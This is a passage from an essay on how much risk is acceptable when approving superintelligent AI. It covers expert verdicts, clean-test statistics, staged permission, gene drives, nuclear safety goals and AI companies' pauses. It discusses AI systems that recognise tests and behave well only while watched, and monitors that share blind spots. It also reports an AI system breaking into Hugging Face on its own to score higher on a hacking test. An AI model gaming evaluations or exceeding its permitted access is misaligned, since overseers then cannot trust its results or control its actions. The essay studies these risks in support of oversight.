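If the loss is 1,000, the tolerable risk is about 9%, so the verdict could still justify going ahead. The tolerable risk falls to 0.1% if the loss is 100,000, and then no verdict from this process could justify the step. More careful work within the same argument would lower the stated figure but leave the 1% unchanged.

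The 5% is invented, and it is lower than most of the reversal rates researchers have found for medical practices. It may also be too low because some mistaken verdicts are never discovered and so never overturned. To bring the risk down to 0.1% without changing the other figure, the experts would have to be wrong less than once in 200 verdicts.

A second line of argument could achieve this more easily. If two arguments each fail 5% of the time, and their failures are independent, both fail only 0.25% of the time, and the risk falls to 0.05%. The physicists who studied black holes used this approach when they argued that black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would keep an electric charge that made cosmic rays a fair comparison, and that any dangerous ones would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

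But arguments about one system often fail together. With the figures above, the combined risk exceeds 0.1% if the second argument fails more than one time in ten when the first has failed. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe experiments in which separate teams wrote different programs for the same task. Running the programs together improved reliability much less than it would have if their failures had been independent, partly because an input that was hard for one team was usually hard for the others. Experts who give separate reasons for trusting a superintelligent system may likewise all be misled by whatever makes that system hard to understand.

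Developers could at least state how confident they are in their safety arguments. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it usually ends in a yes-or-no claim. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies a method for attaching a probability to such a claim, using the example of a claim that a model cannot help with cyberattacks. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that certainty about safety is rarely possible and that expert judgement will probably always play a part. A cautious regulator who didn't know what would follow if the argument were flawed could assume the worst, in which case 99% confidence in the argument would leave a risk of up to 1%.

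### What tests without failures can show

Testing seems to avoid the weaknesses of argument. The arithmetic is the same as for rare drug harms. If the failure rate is about 3/n, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is 5%. So after n such trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. They need about 30,000 clean trials to support a limit of one in 10,000, and about 3 million to support one in a million.

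Littlewood and Strigini apply this to aircraft equipment that regulators wanted to have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. For someone with no prior knowledge of a program, 1,000 hours without failure give an even chance that it will run for another 1,000. To expect the same of a billion hours, that person would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

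Fixing faults as they appear also becomes less effective over time, because the most frequent faults show up early and the rest are rare. In one military control system, the average time between failures was 289 after about 6,400 time units of testing. After 74,000 units, almost 12 times as much testing, the average was 1,054, less than four times as high. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long run without failures before they can trust the repaired program.

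Computing power has made long tests much easier to run. A million copies of an AI model could together run for a billion hours in about six weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini accept that simulation allows far more extensive tests and point out that they never set a fixed numerical limit. But as tests grow longer, it becomes more important to know that the simulated conditions match real use and that the method of detecting failures works.

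Both doubts are serious for AI. The formula assumes that trials resemble later use, but a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Suppose experts think there is a 5% chance that a system is dangerous, and that a dangerous system would have a 50% chance of recognising every test and passing. An unlimited number of clean trials would reduce the 5% only to 0.025/(0.95 + 0.025), or about 2.6%. To reach 0.1% by testing alone, the experts would have to be about 98% sure beforehand that a dangerous system would fail at least one test. After many clean trials, a reliable way to tell whether a model has recognised a test would therefore help more than running further trials.

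Trials on weaker systems may not count as evidence. Littlewood and Strigini note that experience with earlier products is useful only if the new product belongs to the same group, and that nobody has a convincing way to measure similarity between pieces of software. Even if the new product does belong, the evidence accumulates slowly. If someone starts with no opinion of a method and it succeeds in all n attempts, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Nine safe generations of AI would bring this to 91%, which just reaches the threshold for a loss of 1,000. For a loss of 100,000, developers would need about 1,000 safe generations, and they would have to assume that the first superintelligence belongs to the same group as the systems before it.

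MIRI would deny that superintelligence belongs to the same series as earlier AI systems. The smaller steps MacAskill proposes would make each generation more like the last, but experts would still have to show that no important property had changed.

Mathematical proof could in principle do what testing can't, because a proof covers every case at once. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to make errors in proofs much rarer. They thought the deeper problem was that a proof is about a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and that description may leave something out. Nobody has yet written a formal description of "does not harm people" that would cover everything a superintelligent system might do. Littlewood and Strigini advised either doing without systems whose safety nobody can demonstrate or admitting that the decision to use them is a political one about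 acceptable risk.

### Proposed limits on risk

AI companies have avoided putting a number on acceptable risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the companies' published safety policies, and every company got less than 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no stated way to measure them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) identifies a similar problem with "meaningful uplift", a phrase companies use for the help a model might give someone building a biological weapon. It is also unclear who should choose the number. The 166 experts in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds alone.

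*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, gives one of the few explicit figures. It suggests, as an example, requiring each leading company to keep its existential risk below 1% a month. This limit belongs to the same example as Gan's inputs, in which risk limits reduce the chance of an irreversible AI takeover to about 40% without letting China overtake the United States. Spread over 18 months and three companies, that 40% is roughly 1% per company per month.

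A company that stayed exactly at the cap for a year would run a risk of 1 − 0.99^12, or about 11%, as Gan also calculates. Three such companies would together run a risk of about 30%.

Nuclear regulators accept far less risk. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's policy is that a reactor should add no more than 0.1% to nearby residents' other risks of accidental death. Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp (2026), in *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, surveyed the goals of more than a dozen countries. Many use one in 100,000 a year as a benchmark for damage to a reactor's core, which need not harm anyone outside the plant. Britain has two risk levels for an accident that kills 100 people. New sites should at least meet the first, and the regulator generally stops pressing for improvements once the risk is below the second, stricter level.

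| Event | Limit or target | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Irreversible AI takeover caused by one company | 1% a month, about 11% a year | AI Futures Project |
| Damage to a reactor core | 1 in 100,000 a year | Gordon and colleagues |
| Nuclear accident killing 100 people, basic level in Britain | 1 in 100,000 a year | Gordon and colleagues |
| Nuclear accident killing 100 people, objective in Britain | 1 in 10 million a year | Gordon and colleagues |

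The AI cap is thus about 11,000 times as high as Britain's basic level for an accident with 100 deaths, and the harm it covers is far worse. Koch's *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* reports a much stricter limit from Stuart Russell, who suggested that people might accept an extinction risk from AI of one in 100 million, similar to the risk from an asteroid. Some chief executives put the present risk closer to one in ten, which is ten million times that level.

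The AI Futures Project calls its own 1% cap "enormously high" and compares it with the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. It defends the cap as roughly the best the United States could manage alone, and expects even that to be extremely difficult. The cap is not directly comparable with the nuclear goals, because a government can refuse a reactor and do without the electricity, whereas the AI Futures Project assumes that other countries will keep building AI. In the worked example, if a careless rival were certain to build a system with an 85% chance of being safe, the company's threshold would fall from 91% to 85%, because it would only have to do better than the rival. A worldwide ban that held would remove this reason for accepting a high risk.

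It would also be hard to tell whether a company was meeting the cap. Under the proposal, outside assessors with access to each company would estimate the risk, and the government would average their estimates. METR already does similar reviews, but the risk report the group cites as a precedent contains no numerical estimate. Companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and a hostile government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. The assessors would also have to agree on what counts as an irreversible takeover. They could choose a late sign, such as a billion deaths, or an early one, such as the moment a chief executive can no longer switch off the company's own data centres.

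Nuclear regulators faced a similar difficulty. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, nobody had a method for calculating the overall risk of a US reactor until 1975, so officials had approved plants for years without directly asking how safe they needed to be. When an advisory committee proposed the first numerical goals in 1980, it doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that large-scale fuel melting would happen much less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. It therefore proposed a separate limit on the chance that melted fuel would lead to a large release of radioactive material. British guidance of the early 1990s likewise barred engineers from claiming that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed.

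Nuclear engineers reach very low accident probabilities by combining several barriers whose failure rates they can assess separately. Unlike melting fuel, a superintelligent system might deliberately work against every barrier at once, in which case experts could not multiply those rates to estimate the overall risk.

### Losses too large to weigh

As L grows, the threshold approaches 100%. If human extinction counts as an unlimited loss, no verdict can be good enough, and the same reasoning seems to rule out almost any activity that someone can link to the end of the world. Extending existing rules to extinction creates a similar problem. The Dutch limit on the yearly probability of a nuclear accident falls with the square of the number of deaths. It is one in 10 million for 100 deaths and would be about one in 6 × 10^22 for eight billion, which nobody could demonstrate for any activity.

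Ord and colleagues answer the objection with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world, but not dropping it seems just as likely to, so the two possibilities cancel out. Superintelligence is different because there are known ways it could cause a catastrophe. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that the objection concerns tiny probabilities, while people's estimates for AI are much higher.

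These replies show why a pencil is harmless, but they don't say what to do when both choices carry some risk of extinction. The threshold can include this. Suppose that doing without superintelligence carries a probability w of an equally large loss, for example from an engineered disease that a safe superintelligence would have prevented. Going ahead is then better if its own risk is below

(B + w × L) / (B + L)

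With a gain of 100, a loss of 100,000 and w at zero, the tolerable risk is 0.1%. It rises to 0.6% if w is 0.5%, and to 1.1% if w is 1%. In that last case, the verdict that could not bring the risk below 1% might be acceptable. If the loss is unlimited, the formula reduces to choosing whichever course has the lower risk of extinction. Going ahead can therefore be justified even when the possible loss is large, but those who want to go ahead need evidence that a ban would be nearly as dangerous.

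### Precaution on both sides

The precautionary principle has weak and strong versions. The weak version appears in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, finds this version sensible. It supports starting a ban on incomplete evidence but gives no guidance on when to end one.

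The strong version of the precautionary principle is close to the Statement's condition. Sunstein (2003) summarizes it as an instruction to be cautious until someone has established safety. He objects that regulation also creates risks, so applying the principle consistently would mean forbidding both the activity and the ban on it. For superintelligence, the obvious example of a risk created by regulation is Bostrom's patients who die waiting for a cure.

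The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* replies that the risks on the two sides are often unequal. In its example, saving energy carries no appreciable risk and could replace many offshore oil wells, which could cause a catastrophic spill. This is a good answer to anyone who treats two risks as equal just because both exist. It is weaker for superintelligence, because a long ban could result in many deaths. The threshold formula avoids the paralysis by counting lost benefits in B and the harm of a mistake in L, then comparing the two.

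Sunstein proposes narrower principles to replace the strong version of the precautionary principle. Under one of these, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm and don't know how large or likely it is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein 2018) describes this as paying a premium to freeze the current situation while new information comes in. In the worked example, the premium is the 3% of the project's value that the company loses by waiting. The principle justifies a ban only while people are still learning enough to make the delay worthwhile.

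Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, adds a principle of special precautions against the worst case when harm could be catastrophic. He argues that people sometimes fail to grasp how bad a catastrophic loss would be, and that politicians put off precautions that impose burdens now and bring benefits much later. He also distinguishes risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they don't. Superintelligence is clearly a case of uncertainty, which raises a more basic objection to the whole calculation.

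### Invented probabilities

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) acknowledges that there is no standard method for estimating the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports estimates as high as 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The AI scientist Yann LeCun considers any figure a wild guess, but still thinks an AI catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear one. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that people inside an AI laboratory can use "10%" as shorthand for enormous uncertainty. One can reasonably ask why anyone should put such numbers into a formula.

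*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares the problem with NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was lost in 1986. The engineers who warned against the launch had no large statistical trials either. NASA had to decide anyway, and expert judgement was the best evidence available. The comparison is fair, though those engineers at least had experience with earlier shuttle flights.

A more practical reply is to vary the guesses and see whether the decision changes. The table gives the lowest real risk that a verdict can establish under each set of assumptions.

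| Chance that the verdict is wrong | Risk if wrong: 5% | Risk if wrong: 20% | Risk if wrong: 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 0.25% | 1% | 2.5% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |

If the loss is 1,000, the tolerable risk is about 9%, and every figure in the table is below it. If the loss is 100,000, the tolerable risk is 0.1%, and only the most optimistic combination is low enough. For losses in between, the answer depends more on the guesses. At a loss of 10,000, the tolerable risk is just under 1%, and the risk is low enough to take the step in five of the nine combinations.

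Better estimates of expert reliability would change fewer minds than one might expect, because how sure people need to be depends on how much harm they think a failed superintelligence would do. Someone who thinks the harm would be ten times the benefit of a successful one can accept a fairly ordinary scientific consensus as grounds for deployment. For someone who thinks it would be a thousand times the benefit, almost no consensus is enough unless the experts have several independent arguments or people could still stop the system after deployment.

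## Granting permission in stages

If no verdict is certain enough to justify one irreversible step, a government could divide the step into smaller ones. A company would ask for approval to do something limited, report what happened, and only then ask for approval to do more. Each step should be small enough to undo and should yield evidence about the next. Each also needs a stopping rule, a result agreed in advance that ends the project or returns it to an earlier stage. A company might first train a somewhat stronger model on isolated computers, then use it for a few internal tasks, then let it run the company's research, and finally sell it.

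Granting permission in stages makes a project safer only if people can reverse the step they are testing, the evidence from that step applies to the next one, and someone will really stop the project when the result is bad. An irreversible trial already carries the risk it was supposed to prepare for. If the evidence doesn't apply to the next step, a company can pass every review and learn nothing about the step that matters, and if nobody will stop the project, the reviews only delay it.

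Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, draws a similar distinction in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He separates the ability to build new systems safely from the ability to judge how risky they are and the ability to hold back when necessary. A gate needs both judgement and restraint, because a company may recognise a danger and carry on anyway, or be willing to stop but fail to notice the danger.

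### Three gates and one blind spot

Suppose there is a 5% chance that a system is unsafe. It must pass three gates, each of which catches half of all unsafe systems and never rejects a safe one, and the company abandons any system that fails. If the gates work independently, one unsafe system in eight gets through all three. The chance that a system which has passed is unsafe is then

0.05 × 0.125 / (0.95 + 0.05 × 0.125) = 0.65%

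If the gates share one blind spot, the half of unsafe systems that the first gate misses also passes the other two. The remaining risk is then 0.025 / 0.975, or 2.6%, the same as with a single gate. The middle column of the table shows an intermediate case, in which no gate can detect a fifth of unsafe systems, although each gate alone still catches half.

| Number of gates | Independent | A fifth of unsafe systems invisible to all | One shared blind spot |
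|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 0.65% | 1.3% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 1.0% | 2.6% |

Seven extra gates barely help in the middle column. A company would gain more from one gate of a different kind, such as an examination of the system's internal workings after several tests of its behaviour. No number of behavioural gates would detect a system that recognises when it is being tested.

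Reluctance to stop has a similar effect. If the company acts on a bad result only half the time, each independent gate removes a quarter of the unsafe systems instead of half, and the remaining risk after three gates is 2.2%. If the chance that the company acts falls from 90% at the first gate to 60% at the second and 30% at the third, the remaining risk is 1.7%.

The trials may be dangerous too. Suppose an unsafe system has a one in ten chance of doing irreversible harm during each trial, before the gate can catch it. Counted from the start of the project, the chance of irreversible harm in a trial or an unsafe release rises from about 0.6% to 1.3%. Nearly two-thirds of the 1.3% comes from the trials.

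### Why the right to stop must be credible

Economists who study investment call a staged project a real option if a small payment now buys the right, but not the obligation, to invest more later. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, repeats Adner and Levinthal's 2004 warning that making decisions in sequence does not by itself create an option. The investor must also have a credible right to withdraw, a limit on what they can lose, and a real decision still to make.

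A pilot project has option value only if the firm is willing to refuse deployment afterward. Let V be the profit from deploying a system later, p the cost of the pilot, and δ a discount for delay. A firm that will deploy only if the pilot shows that V is positive can expect −p + δ × E[max(V, 0)]. A firm that will deploy regardless can expect −p + δ × E[V]. If V is equally likely to be 100 or −100, the average of max(V, 0) is 50 and the average of V is zero, so the first firm can expect 50δ − p and the second can expect to lose p.

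The following results show the effect in the earlier worked example, with its gain of 100, loss of 1,000 and 3% cost of delay per period, if the company holds one gate per period.

| What the company does | Value |
|---|---|
| Builds at once | 45 |
| Uses three independent gates and stops at any failure | 81.0 |
| Uses three gates with one blind spot and stops at any failure | 63.9 |
| Uses one gate and stops at a failure | 67.9 |
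| Uses three gates and never stops | 41.1 |

A company that will never stop deployment does worse with gates than without them, even though the gates detect danger, because they only delay the benefits. If all three gates miss the same dangers, a company that is willing to stop should use only one, because the other two add delay and catch nothing the first missed.

Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, models a business that can deploy AI now, run a pilot, or wait. The pilot beats waiting exactly when the expected value of what the business learns exceeds the pilot's cost. Tewari concludes that advice to "start small" is incomplete without an explanation of whether the lessons will still apply at full scale. In this model, the most a business can lose on a pilot is the pilot's budget. The loss from a superintelligent system that escapes during its pilot has no such limit, so the case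 for early experiments applies to superintelligence only as far as the confinement holds.

### Testing organisms that may spread beyond recall

Biologists face the same problem with gene drives. A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it instead of the usual half. Researchers hope to use drives against malaria by making mosquitoes die out or stop carrying the parasite. A drive can spread through a wild population and across borders, even if it harms the animals that carry it.

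Suppose a share q of the gene copies in a population carries the drive. If copying is perfect, the animals mate at random and the drive does them no harm, the share in the next generation is 1 − (1 − q)². Starting from 1%, the drive reaches 47% after six generations and 99% after nine. An ordinary harmless gene would stay at about 1%. Releasing a few animals may therefore have the same final result as releasing many.

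In *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016), the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine recommended testing in phases, from the laboratory to controlled field studies, then staged releases, then monitoring. The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes* (second edition, 2021) lays out a similar sequence. Testing begins in laboratories and indoor cages and continues in field trials where cages or geography confine the insects. Open releases begin only after those trials, and researchers decide after each phase whether to continue.

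Nobody can undo the first open release of a gene drive that spreads by itself, however small the release. Researchers can postpone that step by testing a weaker version. In a split drive, they place one of the necessary parts elsewhere in the genome, where it passes to only half the offspring, so the drive fades out over time. Researchers can use such a version to learn how well the copying works and whether mosquitoes develop resistance, but not what happens when a drive crosses a continent.

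The Academies found too little evidence to support releasing gene-drive organisms, but thought that laboratory research and highly controlled field trials should continue. Staged permission is meant to work this way, with regulators letting the work go as far as the last reversible step and holding it there for as long as necessary. Tests on mosquitoes also give more trustworthy evidence than tests of a capable AI system, which may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

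Drug trials are more forgiving of mistakes. Companies test a drug on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then often on thousands, and independent committees can halt a trial that is going badly. The drug cannot spread to people who don't take it. Companies also stop often. By the Biotechnology Innovation Organization's count, only about 8% of the drug programmes that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 went on to approval. Many of the rest failed because the drug didn't work, and a company can give up such a drug more easily than a product that works well but may be dangerous.

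### What AI companies have adopted

Under the safety frameworks of the largest AI companies, the company names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and promises certain protections before going further. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model with "High" ability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them during development. Google DeepMind's framework is similar and includes early-warning tests meant to alert the company before a model reaches a critical level.

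These frameworks are weakest on the right to stop. OpenAI reserved the option to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. The third version, from February 2026, dropped that promise as a general rule, separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular risk reports. The companies' reason is understandable, since stopping alone may only hand the lead to someone less careful, but a stopping rule with an exception for competition is likely to fail when competition is strongest.

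Nine months after that change, Anthropic did delay a training run. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on stronger models to other projects, including alignment. No safety incident prompted the delay. Anthropic's chief executive argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the size of AI's risks depends on how people build it. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

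Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each record-setting model for research into stronger ones until 14 days after training it. Amodei would like the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days at first and let an agency lengthen it. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of how long these measures would delay dangerous abilities. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the same group's model. The last row, for comparison, comes from a proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) to limit the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable.

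| Measure | Estimated delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts six weeks later | 2 to 3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 14-day wait for every new model | 37 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days to superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
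| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 months to fully automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15% limit on computing power, from January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion" | Larsen and Dean |

Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. The delays are short because Anthropic's researchers can continue their work with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker, while they wait. All these figures depend on the AI Futures Project's view of how fast AI will improve itself, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

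*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. Amodei proposes to slow down, but Häggström thinks the only safe course is to stop the car. The comparison is apt if the driver will learn nothing more about where the edge is, but slowing down does make the car safer if the driver can see a little way ahead and will brake in time.

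What people do during the waiting period matters more than its length. Two weeks would be enough to prevent a disaster if testers found a serious fault on the tenth day and the company then withheld the model. In the sentence that makes the commitment, Amodei sets a period but names no result that would extend it. As it stands, the commitment only requires the company to wait, but it could be changed to make release depend on what testers find.

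Some of the laws Amodei proposes, as Lifland quotes them, come closer to granting permission in stages. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block training and internal use as well as sales. Lifland supports all of this but expects bitter disputes over individual decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

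### Turning a deployment decision into a review

One recent trial shows how a company might find a smaller step when it can't justify a large one. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a 12-week exercise in which the research team played the staff of RobotCorp, an imaginary maker of robots that work alongside people. RobotCorp's chief executive wanted to use an AI agent, based on Google's Gemini 2.5, to write the robots' software. The team had to decide whether this was safe, and especially whether the agent might scheme, meaning secretly work against its users.

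One organisation's approval of a system can be weak evidence for another. The team hoped to reuse an argument that Google DeepMind had published for the same model, but the evidence did not carry over. DeepMind's argument covered use inside Google under Google's own oversight. It also considered only severe harm, which Barrett and colleagues took to mean losses above $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million.

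The team could not make a sound case for deployment, so it asked RobotCorp's head of product development to decide only whether to keep paying for safety controls and evidence, leaving deployment to a later review. Barrett and colleagues note that a decision to halt this work would be reversible. The team had enough evidence to answer this new question, and with a wrong answer the company would lose money and time.

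Granting permission in stages is a sensible way to handle ignorance, and real companies could copy it. But it leaves the hard decision for last, and the company commits more money and careers to the project with each earlier review. That makes deployment harder to refuse, just as Breyer thought officials would be reluctant to tear down a nearly finished project. A company could guard against this by writing down at the first review what evidence it would need to approve deployment at the last one.

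### Speed limits that adapt to evidence

A regulator could set a limit on scale and raise or hold it as evidence comes in, instead of setting a few large gates. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model such limits mathematically in *Technology Speed Limits*. In their model, a company decides at each date how far to scale up a technology that may turn out good or bad, and it can never scale back down. It learns both by scaling up and by letting time pass. The company knows at least as much as the regulator and is keener than society to go ahead, because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm.

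An adaptive speed limit caps the level the company may reach at each date. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information, and revises the cap as it learns. Below the cap, the company may choose any level and pays no tax.

Koh and Sanguanmoo proved that no other rule has a better worst case, whatever the company privately learns and however much keener than society it is. This is because a company that goes slower than the cap has good reason to do so. It may have seen bad signs, or it may want to stay at a low level in case bad news comes later. If the company finds caution worthwhile despite being keener, society gains at least as much from it. Koh and Sanguanmoo also proved that, when the technology has a finite number of levels, the rule is the only one with this guarantee that the regulator would never have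 reason to replace later. This matters for staging because companies will take a stopping rule less seriously if they expect the government to abandon it.

The guarantee covers only the best possible worst case, which can still be bad if the regulator knows little. The model assumes that the regulator can see how far the company has gone and can penalize any breach heavily enough to deter it. It also assumes that harm grows smoothly with the level, so that no small increase takes away everyone's ability to respond. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should decide, and how to enforce them.

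Their model also shows why a stage must be both large enough and long enough, because some side effects appear only after people have used a technology widely for some time. Devoting more computing power to safety research may not shorten the wait by much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that a company that quadruples the share of its computing power devoted to this research learns only 1.5 times as fast.

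### Whether the last step resembles the others

The argument that humanity gets only one chance is also an objection to granting permission in stages. A system may have passed many stages while it was too weak to take control, but the first stage at which it could take control is still new. If the danger is concentrated near the end, as Gan's scenario assumes, a company halfway through the stages with a clean record still has most of the danger ahead of it.

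Suppose the three-gate example also includes a 2% chance that the system becomes dangerous only at the final level, in a way that no earlier gate could detect. With three independent gates, the total risk is then 1 − (1 − 0.0065) × (1 − 0.02), or about 2.6%, and better early gates can't bring it below 2%.

Supporters of staging can at least test how well evidence from one stage carries over to the next. Before each stage, the company could write down what it expects to see. Suppose a team that understands its systems forecasts correctly 90% of the time, and one that doesn't is right half the time. If outsiders start at even odds that a team understands its systems, three correct forecasts raise that chance to about 85%. A single surprise, like the sudden jump in hacking ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, would be a good reason to pause and make the next step smaller.

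This gives some protection against ordinary surprises, but much less against a system that behaves well because it is still weak, since a competent team would also forecast good behaviour. Gene drive regulators have a better approach to that danger. They treat the step that can't be undone as a separate decision and don't assume that earlier success justifies it. The same doubt about whether earlier results carry over applies to Gan's learn-then-replay plan.

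### Whether companies will really stop

Many people inside the companies doubt that a company can slow down on its own. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warned of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had begun competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers left for a more capable rival. Amodei (2026) also warned, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

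Yet companies have sometimes paused. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused its own model training after a security breach at Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. An AI system had broken in on its own initiative to score higher on a hacking test. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first breach he had felt "viscerally". Together with Anthropic's delay, this makes two interruptions within five months, so commercial pressure does not always prevent a pause.

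Neither case is quite the kind of stop that staging requires. OpenAI reacted to an indisputable event, and Anthropic chose its own moment and expected to resume in January. A gate will more often produce a mixed result that optimists and pessimists inside the company can both fit to their views. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) makes the same point about promises to pause under certain conditions, which require companies to act on ambiguous evidence, something they tend not to do. Irving thinks a limited pause that a company starts by itself and ends if nobody follows could be easier to achieve.

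Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. He is probably sincere, but this is a poor stopping rule because the people who would have to change their minds have the most invested in the opposite belief. A better rule would specify in advance which results would require stopping and give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from continuing.

It also helps if outsiders can see whether the company has obeyed. Gan lists what a regulator would have to observe under different rules. A pause requires inspectors to check that work on stronger models has stopped. A rule that researchers may use only older models requires them to check which model the researchers are using (the AI Futures Project's example is a lag of nine months, against Anthropic's 14 days). A ceiling on risk requires them to estimate the risk itself, which is far harder. Lifland's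 group therefore prefers limits on computing power to blocking models that reach an ability threshold without matching safeguards. But such limits slow safe and unsafe projects equally, so they rely less on evidence and lose some of staging's appeal.

Rules that bind every competitor would remove much of the competitive pressure to continue. Governments could also build a treaty containing such rules in stages. Until one exists, a regulator should assume that companies will become less willing to stop as a project nears completion, and should set the strictest conditions for permission at the early stages.

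### Whether postponing failure makes it worse

In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue that safety measures may do harm by succeeding for a while. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet above the ground, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will take her higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is kinder to refuse and let her break a few bones now.

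The argument about AI has the same form. AI is certain to have a serious failure sooner or later, meaning one that directly kills at least 10,000 people. The more powerful AI is when it first fails this way, the worse people should expect the result to be. With safety measures, AI is likely to be more powerful when that happens. Since people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse, they shouldn't adopt the measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle in which plausible premises lead to a very implausible conclusion, and ask their critics which premise to give up.

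Optimists can deny that failure is certain, since safety might improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will. They argue that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires a precision that causing damage does not. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad moment late in AI's development would be enough for disaster. These are reasons to expect failures, but they fall well short of showing that failure is certain. If MacAskill's estimate of a 1% to 10% risk from AI is right, the argument's first premise fails.

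Others reply that safety measures shouldn't be judged by the size of the first failure. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Someone who can protect only the village should do so, although the first successful attack will then be larger. They accept that the effect of safety measures is complicated if later disasters are coming anyway, but they question whether anyone can be sure of that. They give less weight to the hope of learning from a serious early failure, because their reasoning would apply again after that failure.

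Their most useful concession is about measures that both prevent a fall and soften it. Handles fixed to the rock make climbing easier, but a falling climber can also grab them, so they might be worth having even if they let her climb higher.

A gate with a real stopping rule has a further advantage, because a developer that fails the inspection does not go on to build a more powerful system. The premise that safety measures lead to a worse eventual failure does not hold in that case. It does hold when a company finds a fault at a gate, patches it and carries on, or when every gate misses an unsafe system. The argument is therefore a good warning against treating a gate as a chance to make quick repairs.

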